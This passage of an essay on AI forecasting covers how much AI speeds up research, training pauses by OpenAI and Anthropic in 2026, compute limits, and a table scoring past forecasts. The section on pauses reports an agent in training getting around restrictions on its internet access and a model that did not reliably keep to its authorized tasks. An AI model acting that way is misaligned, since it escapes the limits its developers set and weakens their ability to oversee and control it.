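G × (1 − s + s ÷ m).

Suppose half of the twelve years goes into coding and analysis and the other half into waiting to see how real businesses turn out. Making the first half four times faster cuts the total to 7.5 years, and even eliminating it leaves six. If strategic planners have to learn from real long-range plans, automated coders will help much less than they would with a pure software problem.

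Anthropic's staff thought AI made them four times as fast at coding, but the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. By the same formula, a fourfold speed-up doubles the overall pace only if it applies to at least two thirds of the work, and coding may well make up less than that. The staff may also be overestimating the speed-up.

Measures of AI progress don't show a recent acceleration either. The AI Futures Project puts current growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points a year, about the rate Epoch AI found for the period after April 2024. Naam reads OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as roughly flat, and asks where the "intelligence explosion" is. AI might be helping just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, in which case the index wouldn't show its contribution. But a forecast that assumes a large value of m depends on something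 that hasn't happened yet.

Long-range strategic planning by AI could become feasible soon. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research directions, on tasks where a program could verify the answer. Agents did worse in Kirgis and colleagues' trial, where nothing could verify the direction until the end. However, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August to account for developers having to train a new system before they benefit from a better algorithm, and the model now gives very short waits a lower probability.

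### What pauses do to the interval

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorized tasks in tests.

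A two-week pause moves the forecast date back by about two weeks, which is negligible when the forecast is uncertain by several years. But the companies specifically stopped training and running agents with tools, because those agents had caused the trouble, and training them is also the kind of training most likely to produce long-range planning. If such pauses become long or frequent, language models could keep improving while progress on planning slows, and the gap between human-level AI and long-range planning would grow.

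Progress may also slow without anyone deciding to slow it. Lifland doubts that investment in computing power and researchers can keep growing at its present rate for more than a few years, and Astral Codex Ten expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. These limits would mostly come too late to affect a trend that reaches one-year tasks in 2028, but they would affect one that takes until 2032.

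### Who was right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had done somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. By that standard, the software engineering AI that Amodei described in January 2026 could arrive any time up to January 2029.

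| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% a year early |
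| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a very low score can rise quickly. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

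Cotra made the first of these mistakes when she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours on similar tasks. Astra's figure in the autumn was about a working week, so she may have raised it too far, though METR's newer tasks are messier than the ones she had in mind.

This record is a good reason to distrust late forecasts for any task that a program can grade. Someone who forecast the automated coder for the 2040s because AI progress usually disappoints would have to explain why the same reasoning failed so badly on mathematics and programming. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

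People who forecast slow progress in 2025 were using an old trend, and those who have since switched to the new one have already corrected the error, so it isn't a reason to move every date earlier. Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, and Lifland is glad that he kept his 2030 median for a superhuman coder when his own model gave December 2028.

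Nearly all the forecasts that Todd scored are also about tests and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Cotra gave AI a low chance of organizing a 100-guest wedding by the end of 2026. This is the closest thing to a scored forecast about long-range planning, and it still looked right in August.
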